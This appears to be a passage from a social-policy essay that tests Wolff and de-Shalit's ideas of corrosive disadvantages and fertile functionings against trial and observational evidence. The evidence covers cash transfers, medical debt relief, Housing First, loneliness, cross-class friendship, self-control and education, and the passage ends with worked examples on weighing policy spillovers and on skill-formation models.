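Baby's First Years, an American trial, uses random assignment to test whether low income causes disadvantages in children's development. Its researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the federal poverty line, shortly after they had given birth, in four metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month, to spend as they liked, and 600 to receive $20. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from when the children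 were about four and the larger gifts had added up to about $16,000. The researchers had preregistered seven outcomes, including vocabulary, behaviour, early literacy and brain activity, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of them. They had predicted the direction of the difference for six outcomes, and four of those six differences were in the opposite direction.

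The trial had enough families to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is what earlier, non-randomized studies had led the researchers to expect, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It is still a much stronger test than anything Mayer had of whether a modest extra income improves children's development by the age of four.

The trial is less informative about money worries. Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth*, found that over the first three years the mothers with the larger gift spent more money on their children and more time on early learning activities with them. But the gift did not reduce material hardship or the parents' stress, or improve the mothers' mental health. Apparently the families with more money had about as many worries as the others. If so, the trial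 did not remove the worries that Wolff and de-Shalit call corrosive, and cannot show what removing them would do. It does support the other half of their reading, since the money led to more books, toys and reading time, but no gain had appeared in the children's test results by the age of four.

The gift may have relieved so little for several reasons. It amounted to 18 per cent of the average mother's income at the start, and prices rose by about 18 per cent during the study. In 2021, because of the pandemic, the mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in government payments and tax credits, so another $4,000 a year may have made less difference. They also could not count on the money for the whole of early childhood, because the researchers first promised it for 40 months and only later extended it, eventually to 76. But Noble and colleagues point out that tax credits and welfare payments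 of about the same size raised children's school achievement in earlier studies. Parents had to work to get the main tax credit, however, so those studies cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the job.

The effects may also appear late. *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers* (Raffington, Willems and colleagues, 2026) examined chemical marks on the DNA in saliva from 735 of the children. In adults, a score based on these marks predicts disease and death. The children in the high-cash group scored 0.17 standard deviations better, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.32, while their mothers showed no difference. This is weak evidence, as the score was unrelated to the children's vocabulary, self-control or general health, and researchers do not yet agree on what it means in a child. The evidence from brain recordings is similarly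 weak. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan, 2026) found no difference on its main preregistered outcomes, but exploratory analyses found one in a single frequency band. Baby's First Years' *Statistical Analysis Plans for Phase 1 and Phase 2* (2026) cover further assessments at ages six and eight.

Results from other places are somewhat more encouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* found small gains in children's cognitive and language skills in low- and middle-income countries after an average of 3.6 years, but no significant gain in social and emotional skills. Results were better where transfers made up a larger share of a family's income. Timing may matter too. An evidence review described in the University of Glasgow's *Cash transfers improve birth outcomes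 and support child development* (2026) favours regular payments that begin early in pregnancy, whereas Baby's First Years began after the birth.

The size of a transfer can matter more than these averages suggest. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) followed 6,000 extremely poor households in rural Bangladesh for eleven years. BRAC, a development organization, gave some of them cows, and a lottery decided which villages got the programme first. Households that the cow lifted above a certain level of assets went on to acquire more, and moved from casual labour into running small livestock businesses. Those that stayed below that level tended to slide back.

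Suppose the threshold is 500 and two households are each given a cow worth 400 (both figures are invented). The one that already owned 150 now has 550, and its assets grow. The other, which owned 50, now has 450 and in a few years may be as poor as before. An evaluation that reported only the average gain would not show what happened to either household.

The lottery shows the average effect of the cows, but it does not by itself prove that there is a threshold, because households that began with 150 may have been more skilful or energetic than those that began with 50. If that were the explanation, the slightly richer households in the villages without cows should have pulled ahead too, and they did not. Balboni and colleagues conclude that the households lacked assets, not ability. That makes a lack of assets corrosive in a strict sense, since it keeps people in the kind of work that leaves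 them without assets. It also means that a trial with too small a transfer could find almost nothing where a larger one would have changed people's lives. Nobody knows whether that is true of Baby's First Years. A monthly allowance for an American mother is very different from a cow, and there is no evidence of a similar threshold for her child's vocabulary.

### Debt

De-Shalit and Wolff were unsure whether uncontrollable debt is corrosive, but surveys make it look clearly so. Two in five Americans have medical debt, and 63 per cent of households with such debt report spending less on food and clothing because of it. People with medical debt also tend to be in worse health, but reverse causation would produce the same correlation, since people usually get into medical debt by falling ill without enough money to pay.

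In *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) tested this with RIP Medical Debt, a charity that buys and cancels unpaid medical bills. Between 2018 and 2020 it cancelled bills with a face value of $169 million for 83,401 people, whom the researchers had selected at random. One experiment covered hospital bills about a year old, just before the hospital would have sold them to a debt collector. It compared 14,377 people, who had an average of $1,321 cancelled, with 61,496 who got no relief. The other covered bills that collectors had been chasing for several years, and compared 69,024 people, who had an average of $2,167 cancelled, with 68,014 who got no relief.

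The cancellations did very little. The researchers surveyed 2,888 people from the hospital experiment. Depression was 3.2 percentage points more common among those whose bills the charity had cancelled. That difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a fall in depression of more than 0.6 points. The typical expert they polled had predicted a fall of 7 points. The researchers detected no average effect on anxiety, general health, use of health care or financial well-being, and people had as many overdue accounts as before. People became slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills, perhaps because they now expected someone to cancel those too. The one clear benefit went to people whose debts the collector would otherwise have reported to credit bureaus. Their credit scores rose by 3.4 points on average, and their credit limits by $340.

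These results are strong evidence against the idea that old medical bills make indebted people ill, but weaker evidence against the idea that uncontrollable debt is corrosive. The charity could buy the hospital bills for 5.5 cents on the dollar, or about $73 a person, because few people were ever going to pay them. Cancelling them therefore saved people hardly any money. Many were also in financial distress for other reasons, so those whose finances were out of control probably still couldn't control them after the letter arrived.

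Debt relief that changes more about a person's finances seems to achieve more. Kluender and colleagues cite studies in which bankruptcy protection and student loan forgiveness improved people's finances and raised their earnings. They also cite a study from poorer countries in which most people whose debts were paid off were in debt again within six weeks, presumably because they still had the same reasons to borrow.

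Help may also do more if it comes soon after the illness, before the bill reaches a collector, as Kluender and colleagues expect. The Oregon lottery, in which insurance against medical bills reduced depression, supports this only weakly, because the insurance also paid for treatment. It seems sensible for an official to focus on debts that take money from the household every month rather than those that mostly sit on a collector's books.

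### Homelessness

De-Shalit and Wolff were more confident about homelessness. Here too, causation could run the other way, because mental illness and addiction can cause people to lose their homes. Many older programmes took this view and required homeless people to become sober or accept treatment before they could have a home. Housing First programmes offer a permanent home immediately, without such conditions, and provide support. Trials of Housing First therefore come fairly close to removing homelessness while leaving people's other problems in place.

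The largest was a Canadian trial of 1,198 homeless adults with mental illness in four cities, reported by Stergiopoulos, Hwang and colleagues (2015) in *Effect of Scattered-Site Housing Using Rent Supplements and Intensive Case Management*. The researchers randomly assigned 689 of them to Housing First, which gave them help with the rent and a case manager, and left the other 509 to use existing services. Over two years, the Housing First group spent between 63 and 77 per cent of their days in stable housing, depending on the city, compared with between 24 and 39 per cent for the others.

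Health-related quality of life rose by between six and seven points on a 100-point scale in the Housing First group, but it rose by almost exactly as much in the comparison group. Anyone who had followed only the people with new homes would have credited the homes with the improvement. People often enter a study like this at a particularly bad moment and recover somewhat whatever happens, so a comparison group is needed to tell whether the homes made a difference.

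*Breaking the Homelessness-Jail Cycle with Housing First* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Denver with 724 homeless people whom the police had arrested repeatedly. Over three years, those offered supportive housing had 34 per cent fewer contacts with the police and 40 per cent fewer arrests than the comparison group. This is good evidence of corrosion. Living within the law, one of the functionings on Wolff and de-Shalit's list, is harder for people without a home, who have to sleep and drink in places where both may be offences. In this case, much of the effect also went away quickly once the cause was removed.

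Health does not seem to respond in the same way. *Permanent Supportive Housing* (2018), a report by a committee of the American National Academies, found no substantial evidence that such programmes improve health, except among people with HIV or AIDS. Perhaps the participants were ill before they became homeless and would have stayed ill anywhere. Or years on the street may have damaged their health in ways that a flat cannot repair. The difference matters for policy, because preventing homelessness would prevent the illness only if the second explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to help a random selection of people at risk of losing their homes to keep them, then compare their health some years later with that of people who were not helped.

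## How to find functionings that improve others

Supportive housing in Denver cut arrests, but similar programmes have done little for most people's health, so even a well-chosen remedy may improve only part of a life. Wolff and de-Shalit also hope to find achievements that, once secure, improve much of the rest of a person's life. They call a truly fertile functioning a "golden lever" of social policy (p. 136). To find one, an official must first know what to measure, and Nussbaum thinks they left this unclear.

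### Having friends or being able to make them

Nussbaum agrees that affiliation is probably fertile, but asks whether the benefit comes from the functioning (having friends and belonging somewhere) or the capability (being able to form such ties). She suspects that in Wolff and de-Shalit's term "fertile functioning", "alliteration has superseded theoretical clarity" (p. 44).

Two widowers may both go weeks without seeing anyone. One has old friends and a club nearby but prefers his garden, while the other longs for company but cannot manage the stairs. They have the same functioning but different capabilities. If people benefit from actually having company, both men are at risk. If being able to have company is enough, the gardener should do about as well as his sociable neighbours.

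If the capability is what matters, the council can install a lift and leave both men alone. If the functioning matters, it has a reason to coax the gardener out. Nussbaum would not want it to press him, because she thinks governments should give adults capabilities and let them decide whether to use those capabilities. She makes an exception for children, who may have to go to school so that they have more capabilities later. So if only the functioning is fertile, a government that follows her advice will get the wider benefits only from people who take up what it offers.

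Nussbaum's example of a fertile capability is access to credit, which she takes from Vasanti's story. But Vasanti took out a loan and used it, so the story does not show that merely being able to borrow would have helped her. Nussbaum's example of land ownership fits better. She observes that owning land can protect a woman from domestic violence and give her a way out of a marriage. A husband may treat his wife better because she could leave, so the option can help her even if she never uses it.

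Credit can work in the same way. In Bangladesh, Gregory Lane arranged for a microfinance lender to promise a randomly chosen group of farmers a loan if a flood came. These farmers invested more in risky crops before any flood, and before they had borrowed anything under the scheme. This is good evidence that a capability can be fertile even before people use it, provided they can count on it.

De-Shalit and Wolff replied to Nussbaum in their 2013 article that the line between functionings and capabilities is hard to draw, because many functionings are capabilities for something else. Literacy is a capability and reading is a functioning, but reading is also a capability for studying or driving. They added that researchers can observe functionings much more easily than capabilities. They offered "fertile advantages" as a neutral term for anyone who would rather not choose between the two.

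Their second point is a good reason for an official to count friendships instead of opportunities for friendship. The first is true but does not answer the question, because even if reading is a step towards studying, we can still ask whether a person gains from reading or only from knowing how to read.

An experiment could test whether isolated older people benefit from attending a social club or simply from being able to attend. Suppose a council randomly divides 900 of them into three equal groups. The first gets nothing new. The second is offered free taxis to the club whenever they like. The third gets the same offer, and a volunteer calls every week to go with them. Suppose 20 per cent of the second group and 70 per cent of the third become regulars (all these figures are invented). If attending raises a person's health score by 10 points and the option alone does nothing, the average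 gain will be 0.2 × 10 = 2 points in the second group and 7 in the third. If the gain comes from being able to go, the two groups will gain about equally.

Suppose the gains are 5 and 8 points. The 3-point difference comes from the extra 50 per cent of people who attend, so attending is worth 6 points to each of them. Attending accounts for only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 of the second group's 5 points, and the remaining 3.8 come from having the option. This assumes that the volunteer's visit helps only by getting people to the club, and that reluctant members benefit as much as keen ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, but a survey that records only who has friends doesn't provide the data for even this estimate.

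### The case for affiliation in *Disadvantage*

Wolff and de-Shalit present their evidence that affiliation is fertile, much of it from their interviews, on pages 138 to 142. Interviewees described affiliation as a kind of immunization that helps people avoid losing other functionings completely, though it does not replace them. Some said that people who belong to a group are more confident in dealing with the authorities. A woman who worked in an advice centre in one of Britain's poorest neighbourhoods called its church, clubs and bingo halls a lifeline. Two volunteers in Jerusalem compared two poor neighbourhoods and found people more hopeful of escaping poverty in the one with a strong sense of community.

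These people know the places they describe, and they suggest plausible ways in which affiliation could help, but their stories usually contain more than one possible cause. Most residents of the hopeful neighbourhood in Jerusalem had come from the same country and shared a language, which may have helped them find work as well as friends. A formerly homeless man told Wolff and de-Shalit that his family had been poor but well supported in a London slum until the government demolished it. The community fell apart, and the family ended up homeless and unemployed. He blamed the loss of the community, but the demolition had also destroyed the family's home.

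In a study of Israelis who were 70 in 1990, 29 per cent of those who had not felt lonely were dead by 2002, compared with 61 per cent of those who had. The deaths cannot have caused the loneliness, which came first, but poor health or the loss of a husband or wife could have caused both. Illness would have to be much more common among the lonely to explain the whole gap. If 70 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy people died over the twelve years (invented figures), 82 per cent of the lonely would have to have been ill, compared with 18 per cent of the rest.

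Wolff and de-Shalit took these figures from a newspaper, *Haaretz*. They very probably describe the Jerusalem Longitudinal Cohort Study, which also began with people aged 70 in 1990. Stessman, Rottenberg and colleagues analysed that cohort in *Loneliness, health, and longevity* (2014). They found, by contrast, that lonely participants were no more likely to die between 70 and 78 than the others, after allowing for people's circumstances and health at the start. People who felt lonely at 78 or 85 were also no more likely to die in the years that followed. Loneliness did not predict a later decline in mood, cognition or everyday abilities either. The researchers excluded participants who were depressed, but including them did not change the overall result.

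This doesn't fully refute the newspaper's figures. Stessman and colleagues counted people who felt lonely even "rarely" as lonely, which may have hidden a risk among those who felt lonely often. Even by this broad definition, only 95 of the 340 people in the main analysis at age 70 were lonely. Adjusting for health at 70 would also remove from the estimate any harm that loneliness had already done by then. Still, an official should not rely on the comparison of 29 with 61 per cent, because the gap may largely reflect who was already ill.

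Further evidence comes from the sociologist Eric Klinenberg's book on the Chicago heat wave of July 1995, which killed more than 700 people. Klinenberg compared the adjacent neighbourhoods of North and South Lawndale. Both had many poor old people living alone, but the death rate was about ten times higher in North Lawndale. Wolff and de-Shalit stress that people who feared crime stayed indoors with their windows shut. Elsewhere, equally poor people survived because they lived with others, had regular visitors, or had safe places to go, such as air-conditioned cafés and shops. Wolff and de-Shalit count all of these as aspects of affiliation.

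But a cool café also protects a person who knows nobody in it, so this part of the explanation may be about air conditioning and safe streets. Epidemiologists compared 339 people who died with neighbours of about the same age who survived. People who lived alone had roughly twice the odds of dying. People confined to bed had more than five times the odds, and people with a working air conditioner had odds about two-thirds lower. Someone who cannot get out of bed is likely to have fewer visitors and is also more vulnerable to heat, so some of the protection that seems to come from friends must come from good health. The sociologist Mitchell Duneier also objected that a difference between two neighbourhoods does not show that the isolated people in them were the ones who died.

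Wolff and de-Shalit describe a then-unpublished study in which Orit Nuttman-Shwartz and Rachel Dekel interviewed about 180 people in a town and a kibbutz near the Gaza border that had come under missile fire. Some residents had become depressed, while others felt that coping had made them stronger. Of the characteristics the researchers examined, only affiliation to the community predicted who coped.

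Everyone in this study faced a similar danger, so it is more informative than a comparison of rich and poor areas. But depression makes people withdraw, so a resident interviewed after the attacks may have felt detached because he was depressed. The residents who coped also reported that their attachment had grown during the attacks, which suggests that coping also affects affiliation. And if researchers test twenty characteristics that make no difference, on average one will look significant by chance. A study that chose affiliation as its hypothesis in advance, and asked people about it before the missiles fell, would avoid most of these problems.

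### Loneliness and death

Much larger studies have since found that, on the whole, lonely people die earlier, though by a much smaller margin than the newspaper reported. Harvard Health Publishing's *Loneliness linked to cognitive decline and early death* describes a 2026 analysis of 11 long-term studies of 175,070 people aged 50 and over in 18 countries. People who felt lonely were more likely to develop memory and thinking problems and to die earlier. The World Health Organization's 2025 report on social connection estimated that loneliness affects one person in six and is linked to about 871,000 deaths a year.

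An estimate of this kind depends on the share of people who are lonely and their extra risk of dying. If one-sixth of a population is lonely and their risk of dying is 14 per cent higher, loneliness accounts for about 2.3 per cent of deaths. This is correct only if loneliness causes all of the extra risk. If half of it comes from illnesses that also make people lonely, the true share is about half as large.

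Some of the extra risk almost certainly comes from illness. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared adults whose medical records contained a diagnosis of loneliness with similar adults who had none, about 29,000 in each group. In the first year, 4.4 per cent of the lonely group and 3.0 per cent of the others died. The lonely group's death rate was 52 per cent higher over that year, but only 29 per cent higher over five years. More than half of the five-year gap in survival had opened in the first year. Loneliness is unlikely to kill people that quickly. Even though the groups were matched, a more natural explanation is that doctors are more likely to notice and record loneliness in patients who are already seriously ill.

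The result also depends on how researchers ask about loneliness. *Predictive role of loneliness on mortality before the age 85 years* reports that, in a large American sample, moderately lonely people had a 23 per cent higher risk of dying before 85 and severely lonely people a 36 per cent higher risk, after adjustment for health and many other factors. When the researchers replaced their eleven-question scale with a three-question one, the estimated increase was only 14 per cent and could have been due to chance. The Seven Countries Study's *Loneliness and mortality in the Zutphen cohort of elderly men* reports no link among elderly men in the Dutch town of Zutphen, whom researchers followed for 25 years.

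Loneliness also differs from being alone. The Dutch researchers defined it as a gap between the relationships a person wants and those she has, so the widower who prefers his garden is isolated but not lonely. Among 6,500 English people aged 52 and over, both isolated people and lonely people died earlier. After allowing for background and initial health, isolation still predicted death, but loneliness did not. *Six-year mortality associated with living alone and loneliness* (Novak, Waern and colleagues, 2023) found that Swedish men in their seventies who lived alone had 2.4 times the death rate of men who lived with someone. That figure is imprecise because only 72 of the 778 people in the study died.

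These findings slightly favour the view that the benefit comes from the functioning rather than the capability, since actual contact seems to matter more than whether people feel they have enough of it. For example, a wife may notice that her husband is having a stroke whether or not he enjoys her company. But most people who live alone at 75 did not choose to, so many of those without company also lack the capability for it, and we cannot tell from these studies which of the two caused the harm.

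All of these studies also compare people who have little contact with people who have an ordinary amount, so at best they show that isolation is corrosive. They don't show that someone with a few good friends would be healthier with more.

### Friends and income

Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees thought that community life helps people out of poverty. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea with data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, using their 21 billion Facebook friendships as a proxy for friendships in real life. For each county they measured how often people in the poorer half of the population had friends in the richer half, how tightly knit friendships were (for example, whether a person's friends knew each other), and how common volunteering and civic organizations were. They then compared these measures with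 the adult incomes of children who had grown up in poor families in each county.

Upward mobility tended to be higher in counties with more friendship across classes. The correlation was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Minneapolis, 49 per cent of poorer people's friends were in the richer half, compared with 32 per cent in Indianapolis. Children from low-income families in Minneapolis reached on average the 43rd percentile of household income at age 35, or about $34,300, compared with the 34th percentile, or about $24,700, in Indianapolis.

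Close-knit friendships and civic life had almost no such relationship with mobility. One widely used index of participation in civic organizations had a correlation of 0.06. This is a problem for Wolff and de-Shalit's use of "affiliation", which covers friends, supportive ties and a sense of belonging. The neighbourhood in Jerusalem where most residents came from the same country seems to have had plenty of all three. In America, children from poor places with strong ties of that kind do not generally move up the income scale, perhaps because friends who are equally poor know of few good jobs. Belonging may still make such places happier and safer.

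The correlation does not show that richer friends raise children's incomes. Mobility itself could create such friendships, since a child who rises out of poverty may keep her old friends, who then count as poorer people with a richer friend. Chetty and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with friendships formed in childhood, before anyone had an adult income. The correlation was 0.44 for Facebook users' high school friends and 0.62 for teenagers on Instagram, so reverse causation can explain only a small part of the relationship. Counties with mixed friendships may also have better schools or jobs, and that explanation is harder to rule out.

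Their companion paper, *Social Capital II*, examines why poorer people have so few richer friends. About half of the gap arises because they meet fewer richer people at school, at church and in other groups, and the other half because they befriend fewer of the richer people they do meet. A council that mixed rich and poor children in the same school would give all of them the opportunity to make friends across classes, but many of those friendships would not form. If friendships are what help children, the council would also have to pay attention to what happens inside the school.

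Experiments have come closer to establishing cause in the case of jobs. The People You May Know feature on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, suggests new contacts to members. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, analysed experiments that randomly varied these suggestions, so that some members were offered more "weak ties", meaning people they hardly knew. Over five years, the experiments involved more than 20 million people, who formed 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

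Weak ties led to more job changes than strong ones, though the most useful contacts were only moderately distant, with a few mutual connections. Weak ties helped more in highly digital industries, and strong ties helped more elsewhere. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the experiment is evidence against some scholars' view that strong ties are generally more useful for finding work.

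So having the right acquaintances can improve one's control over one's environment, which includes fair access to work. But a LinkedIn contact one has never met offers little support or belonging. The experiments show only that information about jobs travels through networks, not that affiliation improves a life in general. LinkedIn's members are also better placed than the people Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed. And a member who hears about a vacancy from a contact may get the job instead of somebody else, so the number of job changes overstates the total benefit.

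### What happens when people get company

If affiliation is fertile, a programme that relieves loneliness should bring other improvements too. Maninder Kahlon and colleagues tested this in Texas in the summer of 2020 with 240 clients of a charity that delivers meals. For four weeks, volunteers briefly trained in empathetic conversation telephoned half of them, at first every weekday. The people who received calls became less lonely than the others, and also less depressed and anxious.

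This gain goes only slightly beyond loneliness. Questionnaires about loneliness and depression cover overlapping feelings, so a cheering phone call will tend to improve both scores. Wolff and de-Shalit distinguish advantages that go together only because of how a society arranges things, such as education and high pay, from those that go together because one is part of the other, such as, in their view, education and personal fulfilment (pp. 153–154). Company and good spirits may be related in the second way. Improvements in something clearly separate, such as physical health, income or housing, would be better evidence that affiliation is fertile.

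A large American trial called ENRICHD measured physical health. It recruited 2,481 people who had just had a heart attack and who were depressed, lacked social support, or both. Half of them received cognitive behavioural therapy, which for isolated patients included help with building relationships. Six months later they were less depressed and felt better supported than the others. But over an average of 29 months, about 24 per cent of the patients in each group died or had another heart attack. The difference in support between the groups was modest, because the comparison group had also improved somewhat, and a larger difference might have done more. If isolation does its harm over decades, people whose arteries are already damaged may also be the wrong people to test.

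The trials provide evidence of short-term improvements in mood, but hopes of wider benefits rest mostly on observational studies. There is still a good case for a befriending service, because loneliness is bad in itself and telephone calls are cheap. A council should not expect such a service to reduce hospital admissions or unemployment, and should measure those outcomes if it has promised them.

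### Self-control

In their 2013 article, De-Shalit and Wolff call affiliation a speculation and mention another candidate, self-control, for which they say evidence has been growing. The best-known evidence comes from Dunedin in New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, trained observers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11. Terrie Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in 2011 that, at age 32, 43 per cent of the fifth with the least childhood self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13 per cent of the fifth with the most. For multiple health problems, the figures were 27 and 11 per cent.

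The differences remained after the researchers allowed for intelligence and the social class of the child's family. They were also gradual, with even children of above-average self-control doing worse than those who had more. This matters because a fertile functioning should help people who are not already badly off. To account for other features of the family, the same team examined 509 pairs of British twins. The twin with less self-control at 5 was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at 12. Twins share their parents, home and neighbourhood, so none of these can explain the difference. But non-identical twins differ genetically, and even identical twins can have different illnesses and friends.

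Another famous line of research began with the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel developed at Stanford University. A child of about 4 can eat one treat now or have two if she waits until the adult comes back. In Mischel's small samples, children who waited longer later did better in school. In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the analysis with a more varied sample of 918 American children. The link between waiting at 4 and school achievement at 15 was about half as strong as in Mischel's samples, and it shrank by a further two-thirds when they took account of the child's family, home and early abilities. A later analysis found that the test did not reliably predict how people were doing at 26.

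These results are stronger evidence against the marshmallow test as a measure of self-control than against the importance of self-control. A child may fail to wait because she is hungry, or because adults have broken promises to her before. The Dunedin researchers averaged many people's judgements over eight years, which should give a much better measure. Some of the factors Watts and colleagues adjusted for may also have depended on self-control, just as poor sleep may be part of how debt harms health. Neither study deliberately changed children's self-control.

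In a German trial published in 2022, Daniel Schunk, Ernst Fehr and colleagues randomly chose which first-grade classes would have a short unit on self-regulation in the ordinary timetable. The children learned to imagine achieving a goal, think about what might get in the way, and make a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Their impulse control improved, and over the following year so did their reading and their ability to spot careless mistakes. Three years later they were more likely than the other children to enter the most academic type of secondary school.

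Of the examples so far, this comes closest to demonstrating a fertile functioning, because the lessons changed one ability and others improved later. It doesn't quite prove that self-control was the cause, because planning for obstacles might help a child read better even if she is no better at resisting temptation. The later gains were also all in education. Nobody will know for many years whether the children will be healthier or less often in trouble with the police, as the Dunedin study would predict.

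### Education

Wolff and de-Shalit are more cautious about education than the many people, especially teachers, who would call it the most fertile functioning (pp. 142–144). They accept that good teaching in the first two or three years of life is highly fertile, and that educated people are healthier. They are surest about what happens to people without education. In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3 per cent among people with up to four years of schooling and 4.5 per cent among those with sixteen or more. These figures are correlations too, and a child who leaves school at ten usually has other troubles, but the link appears in nearly all the rich countries they looked at.

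The benefits of having a lot of education depend on how many other people have it. Economists call goods like this positional. Fifty years before Wolff and de-Shalit wrote, a British degree more or less guaranteed an interesting and well-paid job. Once nearly half of young people have degrees, this can no longer be true, and employers will find other ways to choose among them.

Suppose that a town has 20 good jobs and 100 people who want them, and that employers always prefer graduates. At first, 20 of the 100 are graduates, and they have all the jobs. A charity then picks 10 of the other 80 by lottery and pays for their degrees. When the employers next fill the posts, 30 graduates compete for 20 places, and each has a two-thirds chance. In its evaluation, the charity will find that a degree raised people's chances of a good job from 0 to 67 per cent. But the town has no more good jobs than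 before, and the original graduates have lost as many of them as the new graduates have gained.

A randomized trial can therefore identify a cause correctly and still mislead an official who wants to extend the programme to everyone. This may apply to the German lessons if academic schools have a fixed number of places. Wolff and de-Shalit add that education is only partly positional. If nobody had skills, nobody could do skilled work and everyone would be poorer. A person who can understand medical advice benefits however many others can understand it too.

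Wolff and de-Shalit make a similar distinction about "soft skills", the ability to work the system, such as knowing how to behave in an interview or get a child into a better school (pp. 144–146). Several social workers had said that a lack of these skills marked their most disadvantaged clients. But a patient who knows how to get the best surgeon takes the surgeon's time from somebody else, so teaching everyone this skill would achieve little, and they would rather have hospitals allocate surgeons by urgency or at random. One person's ability to manage a bank account, however, doesn't make it harder for others to manage theirs. An official looking for a fertile functioning should prefer skills like this one.

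By page 142, Wolff and de-Shalit have said there is strong evidence that affiliation is a fertile functioning. But on page 147, after considering a proposal to improve workers' health by giving them control of their firms, they conclude that people know a good deal about corrosive disadvantages, especially in health, but "very little about fertile functionings". On page 154 they say it is easier to establish which disadvantages are corrosive than "to verify beyond doubt fertile functionings", and warn that policies built on hunches or mere correlations could be very damaging.

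The later, more cautious judgement is better, and there is a practical reason for the difference. People lose homes and jobs on a particular date, so researchers can compare their lives before and after, and a charity can give flats to randomly selected people. Friendship and self-control grow slowly, and researchers can't allocate them directly. They can only allocate a telephone call, a lesson or a suggested contact, then measure how much friendship or self-control it produced.

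## How to decide where to act first

Suppose a council can fund one of three proposed new programmes. One would help isolated residents make friends, one would help people into work, and one would improve people's health. The council has rough estimates of how a gain in each area spreads to the others. It still has to compare those gains with what the programmes cost, and decide whether the largest total gain is the right aim.

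### Adding up the spillovers

The numbers in this example are invented. The council scores affiliation, work and health on scales that it treats as comparable. One extra unit of affiliation adds 0.3 units of work and 0.2 units of health. One extra unit of work adds 0.2 units of health. Better health adds nothing to the other two.

A unit of health is then worth 1, and a unit of work is worth 1.2 because it also adds 0.2 in health. A unit of affiliation is worth 1 for itself, plus 0.3 in work and 0.2 in health. The extra work adds another 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in health, for a total of 1.56. If all three cost the same to improve, the council should start with affiliation.

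But the most fertile functioning is not always the best one to spend money on. Affiliation may cost more to improve than work, because a council cannot provide friendships directly. If it costs 1.5 times as much, its gain per unit of cost falls to 1.56 ÷ 1.5 = 1.04, and work comes first with 1.2. Affiliation comes first only if it costs less than 1.3 times as much as work.

The council also has to know whether its estimates are of direct or total effects. A regression that holds people's jobs constant estimates the direct effect of friends on health, while a lottery for places in a befriending scheme estimates the total effect, including any part that comes through work. If the 0.2 came from a lottery, it already includes the 0.06, so affiliation's total is 1.5, or 1.0 per unit of cost, which is no better than health's.

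The example leaves out feedback, such as people making friends at work. If each unit of work added 0.1 units of affiliation, the total for work would rise to about 1.36, and affiliation would reach about 1.07 per unit of cost. It also assumes that every unit does as much good as the one before, whereas a first friend probably helps a person more than a tenth. Finally, it treats the spillovers as known. If lonely people are less healthy only because illness isolates them, affiliation has no direct effect on health, and its gain per unit of cost falls to 0.91, the lowest of the three.

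The most doubtful assumption is that a unit of each functioning counts equally. Pluralists about well-being, such as Wolff and de-Shalit, can reasonably object that the figure of 1.56 adds together things that have no common measure.

Wolff described to Berges a way of coping with a similar problem, that of ranking people by how badly off they are. One collects the different weights that citizens, experts and officials would give to each functioning, and checks whether the ranking stays the same under all of them. Applied to the council's three programmes, the test gives these gains per unit of cost:

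| | Equal weights | Health counts 1.5 times | Affiliation counts 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| Work | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Health | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Each programme comes first in one column. Raising the weight on health or on affiliation by about a quarter is enough to change which programme comes first, and reasonable people could easily differ by that much, so the calculation cannot settle the choice. It can still show councillors what each programme would achieve, for example work and some health, or smaller gains in work, health and affiliation. It can also rule out any programme that does worse than another on every functioning.

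### When to act

The council's calculation says nothing about when in a person's life the help arrives. Economists who study how children acquire skills have a model for this. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, divide childhood into stages and write

θₜ₊₁ = fₜ(h, θₜ, Iₜ).

Here θₜ is the list of a child's skills at stage t, Iₜ is what others invest in her at that stage, and h stands for her parents' characteristics. The function fₜ turns these into her skills at the next stage, and it can change as she grows. The model has three properties that matter for the council:

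- **Self-productivity** means that ∂fₜ/∂θₜ > 0. A child with more skill now will have more at the next stage, even if she receives the same investment as other children.
- **Cross-productivity** means that one skill adds to a different one. If C stands for cognitive skills and N for non-cognitive skills such as patience and self-control, an example is ∂θᶜₜ₊₁/∂θᴺₜ > 0. Cunha and Heckman treat this as part of self-productivity. It is the closest thing in the model to a fertile functioning.
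- **Dynamic complementarity** means that ∂²fₜ/∂θₜ∂Iₜ > 0. The skills a child already has make further investment in her more productive.

In *Dynamic Complementarity*, Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025) define the term narrowly, as the effect of early investment on the productivity of later investment. They show that this effect is the product of three factors: how much skill the early investment produces, how much of that skill survives, and how much the surviving skill helps with later learning. Suppose a lesson at age three adds 0.7 points of skill, 80 per cent of the gain survives to age five, and each point of skill raises the yield of a lesson at five by 0.1 points (invented figures). The early lesson then raises the yield of the later one by 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 points. If any of the three factors is zero, the early lesson does not make the later one more productive.

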